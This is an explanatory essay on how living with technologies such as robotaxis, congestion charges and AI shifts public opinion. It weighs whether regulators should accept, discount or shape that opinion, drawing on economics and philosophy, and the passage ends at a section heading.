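# How deployed technologies reshape the public values later used to govern them

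## How a technology can change the values used to judge it

In September 2023, 44 per cent of San Francisco voters supported letting driverless cars carry passengers on the city's roads, and 51 per cent opposed it. Over the next two years the cars became a regular sight in the city, and by July 2025 support had reached 67 per cent. The figures come from *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a poll of 802 voters for GrowSF, a local campaign group that favours the cars.

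Living with a technology can change what people want, expect and tolerate. Governments consult the public, through elections, referendums and surveys, when they write rules for the same technology. This creates a feedback loop in which a technology changes people's values, those values shape the rules, and the rules affect how far the technology spreads. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have each studied parts of the loop. The practical problem is how rule-makers should treat public opinion that the technology they are regulating has helped to produce.

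### Preferences, values and norms

The economist Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, defines preferences as reasons for behaviour, meaning the attributes of a person that, along with beliefs and abilities, explain what the person does in a given situation. The definition is deliberately broad and includes habits, addictions and moral commitments as well as tastes. A shopper who avoids a product because of a religious prohibition is therefore acting on a preference, as is one who dislikes its taste.

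Public values matter most for regulation. They are what members of a public consider acceptable, fair or worth protecting, as distinct from what they do or buy. Someone can use a product every day and still think the law should restrict it. Behaviour is a poor guide to values because prices, laws and a lack of alternatives can all change what people do without changing their values. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, which others enforce through approval or disapproval, as when they disapprove of pedestrians who jaywalk.

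An endogenous preference is one that an arrangement has produced or changed, and that people later use to judge that arrangement. Economists long assumed that preferences were fixed, because they could then judge a policy by whether it gave people more of what they already wanted. If the policy also changes what people want, it can be judged by their preferences from before or after the change, and the two may rank the options in opposite orders. Bowles concludes that economists who ignore this "can neither accurately predict nor coherently evaluate" the effects of a policy.

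Bowles also gives a way to tell a changed preference from changed behaviour. A new preference should explain what people do outside the setting that produced it. A commuter who takes the bus because of a road toll has changed behaviour. If the commuter moves to a city without tolls and still chooses the bus, the preference has probably changed too. Such carry-over can happen quickly. In an experiment Bowles cites, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours and found shifts in attitudes the tasks did not address, including abstract values about the individual and society. Bowles concedes, however, that little of the evidence on how economic institutions change preferences would convince a confirmed sceptic.

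A technology can also change one kind of preference without changing others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on people's dealings with AI systems, distinguishes momentary wants, practical goals, identities and abstract values, and notes that these can conflict. It adds that asking about a preference helps to form it. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are identical. The choice of answers matters in the San Francisco polls too. GrowSF asked voters whether they supported or opposed the cars. A *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, which Mass Transit carried in 2026, also let them report mixed feelings, and 39 per cent did; 42 per cent called the cars a good thing and 18 per cent were negative. That is still a favourable result, but it falls short of the two-thirds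 majority in GrowSF's poll.

### Learning, caring and adjusting

Public opinion about a technology may change because people have learned new facts about it, because they have come to care about different things, or because they have stopped minding circumstances they cannot change. In the last case, philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, which is a preference fitted to the options a person has, such as no longer wanting what is out of reach. The distinction matters because new facts are a good reason to revise a rule, and a much stronger one than people getting used to something.

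The supporters GrowSF polled mostly gave reasons that seem to reflect learning about the technology. Thirty per cent said the cars were safer than human drivers, and 18 per cent said the service was dependable or efficient. Another 12 per cent said driverless cars were the way of the future, which could express enthusiasm or resignation.

Stockholm's congestion charge is a better-measured case, although it involves a charge and its toll system rather than a consumer product. In January 2006 the city began a trial that charged drivers for crossing a ring around its centre. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys from 2004 to 2011. Among people with an opinion, support for the charge fell from 43 per cent in 2004 to 34 per cent just before the trial. It then rose to 53 per cent four months into the trial, 65 per cent at the end of 2007 and 68 per cent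 in 2011.

Neither learning that the charge worked nor self-interest can explain most of the change in support. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22 per cent, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent, but the share of people who saw benefits rose only a little in 2006 and by 2010 had dropped back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its low point even among people who said that the charge had no effect on congestion. Among the drivers who paid most often, it rose from 15 to 53 per cent. Eliasson finds no single conclusive explanation and suggests several. People may resist any change to the status quo, which after 2006 included the charge. They may also have stopped thinking of the charge as a kind of tax and started thinking of it as an environmental measure, which would mean that they were judging it by different values.

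*Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises more direct evidence for adjustment from the psychologist Kristin Laurin. San Franciscans surveyed after the city's ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect saw it as less inconvenient, and less of an infringement of rights, than those surveyed the day before. Among 248 Canadian smokers, those surveyed again after a smoking ban understated how often they had earlier reported smoking in the banned places. A third study followed 621 Americans through President Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Their views of him grew more favourable once his term began, whether or not they said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion. Laurin takes this as a sign that people talk themselves into accepting what they cannot avoid. However, the study relied on people to report their own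 learning, which they may not notice.

Using a technology does not guarantee learning about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, in which 82 per cent of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 per cent right, compared with an average of 48 per cent for all adults.

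### Six mechanisms of moral change

John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who study the ethics of technology, group the ways technology changes moral beliefs and practices into six mechanisms. They are describing changes in what people consider good or right, and they leave open whether moral truth itself ever changes.

1. Technology changes people's options, usually by adding some. Mechanical ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped, which raised new questions about organ donation and led to the concept of brain death.
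2. It changes the costs of a choice. Cheap, effective contraception made pregnancy from sex outside marriage much less likely, and the taboo on such sex weakened.
3. It makes new relationships possible. Communications technology puts people in touch with distant strangers, and they then have to work out what they owe one another.
4. It changes burdens and expectations within relationships. Email and smartphones led many employers to expect prompt replies at any hour.
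5. It shifts the balance of power. Citizens with camera phones can record police brutality, and governments can use similar equipment for mass surveillance.
6. It changes perception. Ultrasound images present the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient.

Some of the mechanisms can turn people against the technology. Long-haul holiday flights seemed harmless until people learned more about their effect on the climate, and some now think it is wrong to take them. A change in one norm can also change another. Once sex outside marriage became acceptable, more people had children outside marriage, and the stigma against that faded too.

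Contraception also shows how a moral verdict can change while the values behind it stay the same. Someone who objected to sex before marriage only because of the risk of an unwanted child can drop the objection when contraception lowers that risk. Ultrasound is harder to classify, because the image both supplies information and changes what the viewer sees as at stake. Danaher and Sætra do not rank the mechanisms or estimate the size of their effects. Their list helps an investigator find where a technology might have changed values, but showing that it did requires other evidence.

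### Three claims that can come apart

People who complain that an industry has "normalised" its product are usually making three claims at once:

- the technology shifted people's values;
- rule-makers took the shifted values as given;
- the people affected would not endorse the shift.

To show that a technology changed people's values, an investigator needs a baseline, meaning the values people held, or would have held, without exposure to it. To show that rule-makers relied on the new values, the investigator has to examine how they reached their decision. Whether people endorse the change depends on what they would say if they understood how their views had changed.

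There is good evidence that attitudes in Stockholm shifted after the charge began, but less evidence that people's deeper values did. Rule-makers certainly relied on the new attitudes. All the national parties had promised to follow the result of the referendum, which was held after the trial, and 53 per cent voted to keep the charge. A vote held a year earlier would very probably have gone the other way. But Eliasson's surveys give no sign that residents regretted changing their minds, and by 2011 most drivers and most non-drivers supported the charge. Many people would call that a successful policy. Conversely, a technology might change people in ways they come to deplore, while legislators ignore public opinion.

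Endorsement is the hardest of these to test, because people lose track of their own earlier views. In Eliasson's surveys, 29 per cent of respondents in 2006 both intended to vote yes and said they had become more positive that year. In 2007, only 13 per cent said they had become more positive during 2006. People who don't remember having thought otherwise cannot say whether the change was a good one. Researchers therefore also cannot recover a baseline just by asking people what they used to think.

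### How adoption alone can end a majority

Simple arithmetic shows how much the loop could matter. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who do not use a product support a restriction on it, and that using the product lowers a person's probability of supporting the restriction to 30 per cent. If *x* is the share of the public that uses the product, overall support in per cent is

60(1 − *x*) + 30*x* = 60 − 30*x*.

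Support for the restriction is 60 per cent when nobody uses the product, 54 per cent when a fifth of the public uses it, and 50 per cent when a third does. Above a third, most people no longer support it, although nobody has offered a new argument or discovered a new fact. If legislators respond by dropping the restriction, and 80 per cent of people then take up the product, support falls to 36 per cent. A later government that consulted the public would find little demand for bringing the restriction back.

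The result depends on how much use lowers support. If it lowered support by 15 points instead of 30, the majority would last until two thirds of the public were users. If it lowered support by fewer than 10 points, the majority would last even if everyone became a user.

Public support also depends on whether the change in values outlasts its cause. Suppose 40 per cent of the public has tried the product and half of them have given it up. If their old views return when they stop, only the remaining 20 per cent count as users and support is 54 per cent. If the change lasts, all 40 per cent count and support is 48 per cent.

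The example also assumes that non-users' views stay the same, which is doubtful because people are also exposed to a technology indirectly, through other people and their surroundings. Kiefer (2003), in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, describes a Gallup poll from August 1978, days after the birth of the first baby conceived outside the body. Sixty per cent of Americans favoured the procedure and 28 per cent opposed it. Almost none of them could have used it themselves, but 93 per cent had heard about the baby. In the example, if non-users' support for the restriction also fell as use spread, at a rate of 15 points between no use and universal use, the restriction would lose its majority once about 24 per cent of the public used the product.

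### Why users and non-users may differ anyway

A survey that found 60 per cent support for the restriction among non-users and 30 per cent among users would not show that use had changed anyone's view, because people who already disliked the restriction may have been the first to buy the product. Suppose 150 of 300 people support the restriction. One hundred of the 300 adopt the product, and because opponents are keener to do so, only 30 of the adopters are supporters. That leaves 120 supporters among the 200 non-users. Support is now 30 per cent among users and 60 per cent among non-users, but it is still 50 per cent overall, as it was before the product arrived. Researchers call this selection, as opposed to an effect of use. If use changes people's views, further adoption will keep reducing support, but if selection explains the whole gap, overall support will stay the same even if everyone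 adopts the product.

JD Power (2024), a consumer research firm, found that 76 per cent of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 34 per cent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20 per cent of the general population without the experience. The firm reads the gap as an indication that experience drives trust, but its own earlier survey casts doubt on that as a full explanation. *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) covered 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco and described the riders as adopters of new technology. During a ride, 47 per cent of them gained trust and 2 per cent lost it, but 51 per cent kept a trust that was already high. The experience of riding and the kind of people who choose to ride probably both contributed to the gap. Confidence in a vehicle is also different from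 a view about how the law should treat it.

The gap between users and non-users over regulation is much smaller for AI than in the worked example. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 71 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 70 per cent of light users and 63 per cent of heavy users. The groups were small enough that chance alone could account for the eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users. Even if use caused the whole gap, a country made up entirely of heavy users would still have a large majority for more regulation. Heavy users were only slightly less likely to want more regulation even though they were more hopeful about AI, with 29 per cent expecting it to have a positive impact on the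 country, against 9 per cent of non-users.

To tell whether a technology changed its users' values or attracted people who already held them, researchers need to question the same people before and after they adopt it, or compare groups whose access differed for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Governments seldom have such evidence when they must make rules, and there are three main views about how they should treat public values in the meantime. The present-opinion view is that rule-makers should accept public values as they now stand. The discounting view is that values shaped by an interested party should carry less weight in regulating that party. The formation view is that no values are free of outside influence, so governance should address how values form.

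## The case for accepting public opinion as it stands

By July 2025, two thirds of San Francisco voters supported driverless cars. On the present-opinion view, the city's rule-makers should act on that majority, even if the same voters felt differently in 2023 and changed their minds because of the cars. Officials may still argue with the public and correct its factual mistakes, but they should not give an opinion less weight because of where it came from.

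The political scientist Nelson Polsby defended a similar position in 1963, during a dispute about who held power in American cities. The sociologist Steven Lukes quotes him and disagrees in *Power: A Radical View*. Polsby thought that if people from different classes agree about a policy, researchers should conclude that their interests agree too. Researchers who claim to know people's "real" interests can accuse anyone who disagrees of false consciousness, and then no evidence could prove the researchers wrong. The same objection applies to a campaigner who assumes that every satisfied user of a product is a victim of its marketing.

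### Every preference has a cause

People pick up preferences from their parents, schools, friends and surroundings. If having a social cause disqualified a preference, none would be left to consult. Friedrich Hayek made this reply to John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued that producers create the wants they satisfy.

Industry may also have shaped the earlier opinions that a critic might want to restore. San Franciscans who opposed driverless cars in 2023 had spent their lives among cars driven by people, which other companies had advertised to them for decades. Industry may have influenced their opposition at least as much as the support that replaced it.

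The argument that all preferences have causes defeats only the claim that influence of any kind makes an opinion worthless. Some causes are still worse than others. Courts treat a juror who has heard the evidence differently from one who has taken a bribe, even though both jurors' opinions have causes. Critics of an industry can likewise accept that all preferences have causes and still object to particular ones, such as deception.

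### Stable tastes and changing prices

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, including costs that are not part of the listed price.

In their model, households combine market goods with time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as enjoyment of music or social standing. These products have no market price, but producing them has a cost, which economists call a shadow price. Suppose an hour of free time is worth $20 to a listener. As a novice, she gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour of music, so each unit costs her $20. After years of listening, she gets two units from the same hour, at $10 each. Because enjoyment has become cheaper, she consumes more of it. The model attributes this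 change to her greater skill at listening, whereas most people would say that she has acquired a taste for music. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the euphoria a user gets from each dose, so some users take more of the drug while enjoying it less.

Stigler and Becker explain advertising in the same way. If *p* is the shop price of a product and *g* is the benefit that buyers believe they get from each unit, the shadow price of the benefit is

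*p* / *g*.

An advertisement that doubles *g* halves the shadow price. Sales rise, although buyers ultimately want the same things as before.

If this is right, the problem that Bowles raised disappears, because people have the same tastes before and after a technology is deployed. Those tastes produce a single ranking of the options instead of two opposite ones, and rule-makers can use it to judge the technology.

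Stockholm's congestion charge shows how much the model can explain. The model easily explains why traffic fell, since the charge made crossing the ring more expensive. It can also explain some of the growth in support, since drivers may have found new routes or travel times that made the charge less of a burden. But support also grew among people who saw no effect on congestion and who, by their own account, were not getting faster journeys for their money. A defender of the model could suppose they gained something else, such as cleaner air. But if economists can always add another hidden benefit, no survey result could count against the model. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

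*A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) offers an alternative that fits Stockholm better. It describes each option as a bundle of features, only some of which matter to a person at a given time. Preferences can change when different features start to matter, even if the person has learned nothing new. The preferences of residents who stopped thinking of the charge as a tax may have changed in this way. Defenders of present opinion can accept that kind of change, but they can't then cite stable tastes as proof that nothing important has happened.

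### What people learn from living with a technology

One argument for accepting current public opinion is that it is better informed than earlier opinion, so a government that went back to the earlier opinion would be discarding information. For example, a San Franciscan who has crossed the road in front of driverless cars for two years has seen how they behave, while many people in 2023 had to guess.

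Stigler and Becker's account of habit gives this some support. They treat habits as stored knowledge, which saves people the cost of making every decision afresh. Their example is a shopper who keeps buying from the same supplier instead of comparing prices each time. If a search costs *C*, the item costs *p*, and the price the shopper pays drifts upwards by a fraction *d* with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is roughly

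√(2*C* / *dp*).

With a search cost of $10, a price of $5 and a drift of 1 per cent, a shopper should search once every 20 purchases. This habit is sensible, but most purchases rely on outdated information. Long experience of a technology can likewise leave people with opinions that were well founded when they formed them but have not been checked since.

The argument from experience is also stronger for effects that people can observe than for harms that are slow, rare or visible only in statistics. Passengers can tell whether a self-driving car brakes smoothly or arrives on time, but not, from their own rides, whether it crashes less often than human drivers do. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in the Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar point about MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It falsely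 accused 40,000 residents. Each of them could know that the accusation was wrong, but only someone who compared many cases could see that the system was failing. Cuéllar and Huq add that Facebook users seem to underestimate how much an algorithm affects what they see, and that some do not realise it exists.

### Whose judgement replaces the public's?

Anyone who discounts public opinion has to decide by how much. Return to the invented product from the earlier example, where 60 per cent of non-users and 30 per cent of users support a restriction. In a town of 1,000 people with 600 users, the restriction has 420 supporters and fails. If a regulator gives each user's opinion a weight of *w*, and each non-user's a weight of 1, support becomes

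(180*w* + 240) / (600*w* + 400).

With a weight of one half, support is 47 per cent and the restriction still fails, but with a weight of one quarter, support is 52 per cent and it passes. The result flips at one third. The regulator cannot determine the right weight from the survey, so whoever chooses the weight decides whether the restriction passes.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a more general form of the danger in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Some political thinkers divide a person into an everyday self, with its actual wishes, and a "real" self that wants what is rational or good. Anyone who accepts this division, Berlin wrote, is "in a position to ignore the actual wishes of men or societies". Rulers can then force people to do something and insist that they chose it freely. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise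 a milder version in economics, where analysts try to correct for errors in people's choices and work out what a perfectly rational person inside them would have wanted.

Berlin accepts that a government may sometimes be justified in overriding people's wishes for the sake of justice or public health, but he objects to governments that claim to be carrying out those wishes while overriding them. A regulator could meet this objection by saying openly that the majority is wrong and explaining why. That would be more honest than reweighting a survey until it produced the desired majority, but the regulator would still need the authority to overrule the public.

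Democracies usually settle who has that authority by voting. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Waldron imagines a citizen who disagrees with a law and asks why she should put up with it. If an elected legislature passed it, a good answer is that she had as much say as was compatible with an equal say for everyone else. If she asks why her side's opinions didn't get extra weight, the answer is that her opponents could have asked for the same thing. Waldron is writing about courts that strike down legislation, but the argument extends naturally to discounting, because a citizen whose opinion counts for a third because she owns a particular product has not had an equal say.

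Waldron himself sets some of the argument's limits. He assumes that elections and legislatures are in reasonably good order, which may not be true where an industry has bought influence over them. He also accepts that majorities should not decide everything. People in an overcrowded lifeboat, for example, may vote on whether to draw straws but should not vote on whom to throw overboard. An equal vote also does not entitle anyone to have regulators follow opinion polls, which are held without a campaign and which respondents may answer after a few seconds' thought.

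Giving everyone an equal vote also doesn't settle when to hold the vote. If Stockholm had held its referendum before the trial rather than after, every resident would still have had an equal say, but the charge would very probably have lost. People who favor following present opinion can reply that a law should reflect the views of those who live under it now. But an official or company that can set the date of the vote may be able to determine the result.

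### Influence without control

Cuéllar and Huq apply these ideas to AI. They grant that AI systems shape the preferences of the people who are supposed to regulate them. Some critics of technology companies conclude that democratic control has lost its foundation. Cuéllar and Huq divide that worry into two complaints, one about authenticity and one about power.

The complaint about authenticity is that AI helps companies and campaigns spread false beliefs, which leave people with preferences that are not really their own. Cuéllar and Huq reply that if people are so easily duped, democracy and consumer choice both look like bad ideas in general. The complaint about power is that the few firms that own the technology can decide which policies the public considers at all. This complaint would stand even if every preference were authentic, because people might choose freely among the policies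 they consider and still have no say in which ones those are.

The paper takes both complaints seriously but warns against confusing influence with control. Facebook's feed has promoted conspiracy theories, yet its users can still look elsewhere and check what they have read. Governments and businesses shaped people long before AI, and the paper argues that there is no "immaculate 'ground truth'" of preference, untouched by society, the state or the market. It is more concerned about AI systems that hide policy choices from the public. In Michigan, the decision to be harsh on claimants was built into software and into the staffing of an agency that for years employed only 12 people to resolve fraud allegations.

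The history shows that influence is not new, but it does not show how strong AI's influence is. Being able to check other sources protects only people who suspect they need to, and the authors themselves report that many users underestimate what the feed does. The other sources must also be independent of the same systems. In January 2026, one of the authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined the trust that selects members of the board of Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic (2026) states that the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

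Cuéllar and Huq reject the idea that influence makes public preferences useless, but they do not want governments to leave opinion alone. They recommend teaching people, starting in secondary school, to use social media sceptically and to recognise the political choices built into AI systems. They also want the law to make it easier for people to organise. Employees at Google and Facebook have organised walkouts over how their companies used technology, and some 1,400 mathematicians called for a boycott of work on predictive policing.

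Their most distinctive proposal is that the law should draw people's attention to how a technology will change their preferences and behaviour over time. Users could then consult their second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Someone might enjoy a news feed and still not want to become a person who checks it every ten minutes. This proposal respects present opinion because users decide whether they welcome the change. However, their suggestion to fine platforms where misinformation or hate speech passes a set level rests partly on their belief that most people want to be well-informed citizens. If a government acted on that belief without asking people, it would be moving towards the practice that Berlin criticised.

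### When the maker hides the harm

Suppose a company sells a popular home heater and learns from its own tests that the fumes scar lungs after 20 years. It hides the results, as tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking. Seventy per cent of the public oppose any restriction on the heaters. The present-opinion view seems to require the government to do nothing.

Lukes considers this the most effective kind of power because it stops people from having a grievance at all. A government that treats the absence of complaints as consent rules out manipulated agreement by definition. The stable-taste model doesn't help detect manipulated agreement either. In Stigler and Becker's account of advertising, a false belief about a product lowers its shadow price just as a true one does. They do say that heroin users would be worse off if someone stopped them from using it, but only if the users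 had accurately foreseen the consequences, which the heater's owners have not done.

Holders of the view can reply that rule-makers should accept people's values but need not accept their factual mistakes. The owners never decided that a warm house was worth scarred lungs. They care about their health as much as they ever did, but they are wrong about the heater. Leiter's *How Are Ideologies False* separates mistakes about what is intrinsically in a person's interest from other mistakes about interests. The owners' mistake is of the second kind, since it concerns only what the heater does to them. The government should therefore publish the tests, punish the company and ask the public again, perhaps after organised deliberation. Berlin would also object to the deception, since he held that lying to people, even for their own good, treats them as less than human.

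We can test a prediction of what people would want if they knew the truth by telling them the truth. This answers a critic who might say that such predictions are just another way of replacing people's judgement. Lukes also wants claims about people's real interests to rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute, which Polsby had found missing.

The reply works only after someone has found the company's hidden tests. A government that waits for public concern has no reason to look for them, so it needs independent safety testing whether or not the public demands it. The reply is also weaker if the concealment has gone on for decades, because by then people may regard breathlessness as a normal part of ageing and may have become attached to the heaters. Suppose the government publishes the tests, everyone understands them, and 55 per cent still oppose a restriction. Under the present-opinion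 view, the government must accept that answer. Critics would say that the company is still benefiting from its lie. To test that charge, they would need evidence of what people would have thought if the company had published the results at the start.

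## The case for discounting opinion that an industry has shaped

A company that wins people over to its product can gain sales and, later, weaker regulation. The discounting view, which would give less weight to opinion shaped in this way, owes much to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, although he wrote about consumer goods in general, not regulation.

### Do producers create the wants they satisfy?

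Economists usually defend higher production by saying that it satisfies people's wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that this defence fails if production also creates the wants: "Production only fills a void that it has itself created." He compared economists who ignore the problem to a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full.

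Production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have and want it too, and actively, when companies advertise. A later edition of the book put advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, though Galbraith accepted that not all of it was spent on creating wants. He took the success of advertising as a sign that the wants it created were not urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

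Suppose a household wants ten goods and has six, so it lacks four. A factory supplies five more, and its advertising makes the household want five more. The household now wants fifteen goods and has eleven, so it still lacks four. If welfare depends on the gap between what people want and what they have, the extra production has not raised it.

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) agreed that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He thought only the wants for food, shelter and sex were innate. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before she wrote them, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature. By Galbraith's reasoning, literature would have little value. Hayek's example also shows why the gap between what people want and what they have is a poor measure of welfare. A reader who loves Austen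 and owns all her novels seems better off than someone who has never heard of her, although neither lacks a novel they want.

Hayek also doubted that companies have much control over wants. Each company tries to influence consumers, but so do its competitors and the consumers' friends and neighbours. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

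Hayek's first argument refutes the claim that a want is worthless because a producer created it. But if people want a product only because of its maker's efforts, their wanting it is still weak evidence that it does them good. There is better evidence for Austen's novels, since readers still enjoy them two centuries later, when nobody who profited from the first editions is alive to promote them.

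Hayek's second argument applies better to what people buy than to what regulation they support. Makers of petrol cars advertise against one another, so none of them can decide which car a buyer will want. But all of them benefit if the public opposes higher fuel taxes, so competition gives none of them a reason to argue for those taxes.

### Imitation and the limits of advertising

Hayek thought that even if each consumer heard from only one company, the stronger influence of other consumers would soon offset the company's pressure. Bowles's 1998 survey of how markets and other institutions change preferences cites evidence that other consumers do have the stronger influence. In studies of brands of food, soap and films, personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch. However, the company may already have persuaded the consumers who influence others, so their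 influence may not offset its pressure.

Bowles offers a model in which imitation can spread a preference that leaves people worse off. People take up a habit partly because it serves those who have it and partly because it is common. In a simplified version, let *p* be the share of people with the habit, *d* the disadvantage it brings them, and *a* the weight of imitation. If imitation favours whatever the majority does, the habit spreads when

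*a*(*p* − ½) > (1 − *a*)*d*.

If imitation and benefit have equal weight and the disadvantage is 0.1 on the model's scale, the habit spreads by itself once more than 60 per cent of people have it. A company that raised the share to 61 per cent could stop advertising, and the habit would keep spreading through imitation.

Bowles describes five effects of institutions on preferences, and few of them depend on anyone trying to persuade. First, institutions affect how people see a choice. Someone who pays taxes and receives a public service may feel entitled to it as a citizen, while someone who buys the same service is more likely to compare its price with other prices. Second, rewards can change people's motives for doing a task. Third, institutions affect norms by determining who deals with whom and whether people benefit from a good reputation. Fourth, the tasks people do each day shape their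 values. Fifth, institutions change how adults bring up children. In a comparison of 79 mostly non-literate societies, researchers could predict with considerable accuracy from a society's economy alone whether it trained children mainly to comply or to assert themselves.

In one experiment that Bowles describes, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five people decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Each player did best by contributing nothing under the standard rules, but by contributing the maximum under a modified version. After eight rounds, everyone played seven more under the standard rules. Among players who had been allowed to talk beforehand, those who had started with the modified version now contributed significantly less than those who had played by the standard rules throughout, and they showed less concern for fairness in a questionnaire. The modified rules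 had produced generous behaviour without requiring anyone to think about fairness, and the players seem to have lost some of the habit of doing so.

These findings make discounting harder to carry out. A regulator who looks only for deliberate persuasion will miss influences that nobody planned. Discounting only the opinions of a product's users is also not enough, because non-users are exposed to the product indirectly. Bowles cites research by Robert Edgerton on farmers and herders in several tribes. Herders generally valued independence more than farmers did, but farmers in mostly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mostly farming tribes. They had apparently absorbed this value from the people around them.

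Bowles thinks governments have a legitimate interest in how people acquire preferences, because one person's preferences can harm others without their consent, as when people with a taste for smoking fill a room with smoke. He regards this as a kind of market failure. It gives governments a reason to care about how an industry shapes people, but no way to determine how much to discount the resulting opinions.

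### The fox and the grapes

Industries can also teach people to stop wanting things. The philosopher Jon Elster examines this kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983), the origin of the term "adaptive preference". The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because he does not want them. Elster argues that the fox's indifference cannot justify this, since he stopped wanting the grapes only because he was convinced that he could not have them.

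A company could exploit the same process. Suppose it buys a town's bus routes and closes them, and ten years later a survey finds that few residents want buses. The company could cite the survey as proof that the town has lost nothing.

Some adjustments are healthy. An injured athlete who decides to give up competing and learns to love coaching has also fitted her wants to her options. Elster calls this character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes the two cases by whether the person can know why her wants changed. The athlete knows, and she chose the change. The fox has to be unaware of the real explanation, because if he recognised it he could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour. Colburn calls this covert influence and argues that it undermines autonomy, because the person has not decided on the resulting preference.

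Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes Elster's complaint about autonomy from the objection of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They argue that deprived people may report satisfaction with very little, so satisfaction is a poor measure of how their lives are going. Sen often cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken just after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Assigning doctors by these complaints would have favored the widowers, even though widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

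Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that governments should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics.

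### Does this insult people's judgement?

Many people would resent being told that their contentment is only an adaptation, because it implies that they do not know their own minds. The people who make this claim are often richer and more powerful than the people they make it about. A woman who obeys a restrictive custom may understand that she would lose her family's support if she defied it, and she may have made the best decision available to her.

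The philosopher Serene Khader accepts much of this objection in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She complains that Nussbaum relies on persuasive examples without clearly explaining what makes a preference adaptive. Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is at odds with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person might well change after thinking it over and living in better conditions. This definition doesn't imply that the person reasons badly or lacks autonomy. A mother who eats last so that her children can eat, for example, may be reasoning well about terrible options.

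Khader's last condition also lets outsiders check whether they are wrong. They can improve people's options, discuss the change with them, and see what they then prefer. In the town without buses, they would run a bus service for a year before asking residents whether they want one. But Khader's account depends on an idea of basic flourishing, and people who disagree about what makes a good life may disagree about which preferences are adaptive.

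### Preferences that the law has produced

Governments shape preferences too, including those they later consult. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing, a factory and its neighbours will agree on the same level of pollution whether the law first gives the factory the right to pollute or the neighbours the right to clean air. Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, objects that the theorem takes people's preferences as fixed. People often value a right more when the law has already given it to them, a pattern economists call the endowment effect.

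Suppose it would cost $70 per resident to clean up a river. If the factory upstream has the right to pollute, residents might each pay $40 for clean water, and the clean-up looks like a waste of money. If the residents have the right to clean water, they might each demand $100 to give it up, and the clean-up looks worthwhile. Budgets could explain part of the difference, since people can demand more than they can afford to pay. But to the extent that the law has changed how much residents value the river, the government cannot use their valuations to decide who should have had the right in the first place.

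Sunstein, like Cuéllar and Huq, thinks it is sometimes impossible to find preferences that nothing has shaped. The law has to give the right to someone, so a government that claims merely to respect preferences has already influenced them. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a response to another of Sunstein's essays, lists three situations in which he would let a government override the preferences that people reveal as consumers:

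- when citizens have reached a different collective judgement, perhaps out of concern for justice;
- when the preferences have adapted to unjust conditions or undue limits on people's options;
- when choices that seem sensible one at a time harm a person over a lifetime, as with an addictive habit.

The first situation does not support discounting public opinion. If people who drive to work vote for a higher fuel tax, a government that imposes the tax follows their public values rather than their purchases. The second situation is closer to the discounting view, but it applies whether an industry, a government or no one in particular limited the options.

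Sunstein's argument also applies to any new law. If the government gives residents the right to a clean river, they may come to value the river more, and a later survey will then seem to prove the government right. So the argument is a reply to officials who refuse to act because they think they must accept people's existing preferences, but it does not show which preferences officials should try to produce.

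### Four tests applied to one town

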